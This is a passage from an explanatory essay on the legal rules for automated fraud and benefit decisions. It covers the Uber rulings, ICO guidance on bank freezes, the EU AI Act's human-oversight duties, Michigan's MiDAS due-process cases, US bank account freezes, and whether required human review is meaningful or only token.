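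The question is still open because Uber has appealed and no court has given a final judgment, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The fine also covers suspensions over ratings and the lack of information, so its size does not show how seriously the authority took short fraud suspensions alone. In a separate case in March 2021, an Amsterdam court sided with Uber, reasoning that a temporary block had no lasting effect.

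In the same litigation, Uber said that it permanently deactivated drivers for fraud only when two members of its risk team agreed, according to WageIndicator's *March 2021*, and the first court accepted this as human involvement. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal did not, because it wanted evidence of what the reviewers had actually done. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that Uber had failed to show that the reviews were "much more than a purely symbolic act".

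The clearest statement for banks is in the ICO's draft guidance, which says that an automated freeze on a bank account for suspected fraud "can be a significant decision" because of its effect on the person's finances. A 20-minute pause on one transfer would usually affect a customer much less than a frozen account. However, the ICO advises organisations to apply the safeguards to everyone if they cannot reliably tell which people a decision will seriously affect, and a bank rarely knows which late payment will make someone lose a flat.

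An automatic hold takes effect before an analyst opens the case, so her later review does not make the hold a human decision, though a genuine review can make the refusal one. It is therefore safest to keep automatic holds too short and narrow to count as significant, and to have a person decide on anything longer.

HMRC staff made each decision to suspend Child Benefit, but they stopped payments before checking payroll records that HMRC already held. Under the ICO's draft test, a claimant could argue that staff who had not considered this relevant data were not meaningfully involved in the decision. The ICO published the draft after most of the suspensions.

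### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act lists certain uses as high-risk, and Article 14 requires developers to design systems for those uses so that people can oversee them effectively. Reviewers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of the tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying on the output", which the Act calls automation bias. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

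Article 14's requirement of awareness is weak. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, human resources and banking professionals followed a biased model as often as a fair one despite a warning. Article 14 does not require anyone to show that reviewers catch a given share of errors.

The list of high-risk uses includes systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, or to reduce, stop or reclaim those benefits. It also includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, "with the exception of AI systems used for the purpose of detecting financial fraud". Article 14 would therefore normally not apply to a bank's fraud model, but it would apply to a benefit agency's model for stopping payments. The exception appears only in the entry on credit, so an agency probably could not avoid the rules by describing its eligibility checks as fraud detection.

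Changes to the Act in 2026 postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 22 of the GDPR applies in the meantime, and the AI Act's exception for fraud detection does not affect it.

### Due process in Michigan

The US Constitution forbids states to take people's property without due process of law, and courts treat benefits that a person is legally entitled to as property. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court required a hearing, decided by an impartial person, before an agency stopped welfare payments. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it allowed an agency to stop disability benefits first and hold the full hearing afterwards.

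*Mathews* also set out how to decide what procedure is due. A court considers how much the person stands to lose, how likely the existing procedure is to lead to a mistake, how much an extra safeguard would help, and what that safeguard would cost the government. The test resembles the earlier comparisons of expected cost, although judges do not calculate a figure. Where most findings are wrong, as they were with Michigan's automated fraud system, MiDAS, the case for a further safeguard is very strong.

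Michigan's agency sent questionnaires to claimants' online accounts, which many no longer used, and anyone who did not answer within ten days could automatically receive a fraud finding. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals court let claimants sue agency officials for taking their property without adequate notice or a chance to be heard first. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), Michigan's Supreme Court held that claimants could seek money from the state for violating its constitution, and the $20 million settlement followed.

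Neither ruling depended on whether software or a person had made the first finding. A state could let software raise an accusation if the state told the claimant clearly what she had supposedly done and let her answer before taking her money. Under the Constitution, whether she gets a fair hearing matters more than who reads the file first, so adding an investigator would not have cured the lack of notice.

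### Private account freezes in the United States

Due process binds governments, so a customer cannot invoke it against a private bank. Account agreements usually let the bank freeze money it considers suspicious. Federal rules limit how long banks can hold certain deposits, and the FINRA rules described earlier cover brokerage firms. But federal law gives customers no general right to have a person decide on a freeze.

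The main general limit is a federal ban on unfair practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that customers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Customers cannot sue under this ban, so they depend on a regulator to enforce it.

In 2022, regulators fined Bank of America $225 million over its handling of prepaid cards that carried unemployment benefits. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) found that the bank had replaced proper investigations with a faulty filter that automatically froze accounts based on a few simple flags. Later that year, the CFPB found that another faulty filter had led Wells Fargo to freeze accounts, leaving customers without access to their money for at least two weeks on average. A person who lost unemployment benefits by mistake could have a constitutional claim if the state made the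 mistake, but not if a bank did.

State law may add little for bank customers. California's rules on automated decisions will apply from 1 January 2027, but the state's privacy law exempts personal information covered by the federal financial privacy law, including most bank account data.

### Judgement or a signature

Supporters of these duties can cite cases in which the duties forced organisations to justify themselves. Uber lost in the Court of Appeal because it could not show that its reviewers had a meaningful role in its decisions. SCHUFA could no longer send applicants for an explanation to lenders who did not understand its scores. A right to be heard also lets people add facts that were never in the file, which Michigan's agency said often happened at appeal hearings.

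The opposing view is that the law encourages organisations to add token human review. In the EU and the UK, the special rules on automated decisions do not apply when there is meaningful human involvement, so an organisation can avoid them by adding the least review that a regulator will accept. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) acknowledges evidence that organisations apply the requirement for meaningful involvement inconsistently. Green's objection that human oversight can legitimise a bad tool applies to any review that only looks meaningful.

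The tests mostly cover the reviewer's powers and resources rather than how accurately she reviews. A bank could give an analyst authority, training and the complete file, and she might still miss many of the machine's errors, as the security analysts in Bono's trial did.

The all-or-nothing rule can also leave customers with fewer rights when a person, rather than software, refuses their payment. In the earlier example, analysts wrongly refused 300 honest payments. If software had refused them and the effect had been significant, the customers could have demanded an explanation of the decision and a human review. Because an analyst refused them, the customers have to rely on the bank's complaints process and their more general data rights.

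Liability can also make reviewers more likely to refuse a payment. Gilfix and Gicqueau write in *How AI Fraud Alerts May Raise Banks' Elder Exploitation Risk* that records of alerts and review decisions may influence US lawsuits over the financial exploitation of older people. An analyst who releases a flagged payment leaves evidence that the bank had a warning, which adds to the fear of blame that may already make her reluctant.

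Regulators could address part of this by asking for results. The ICO already advises organisations to monitor how often reviewers change automated decisions after a challenge, but this reveals mistakes only when people complain. If 30 of the 300 customers complained and the bank reversed all 30 refusals, it would still need the random check described earlier to estimate how many of the other 270 refusals were mistakes.
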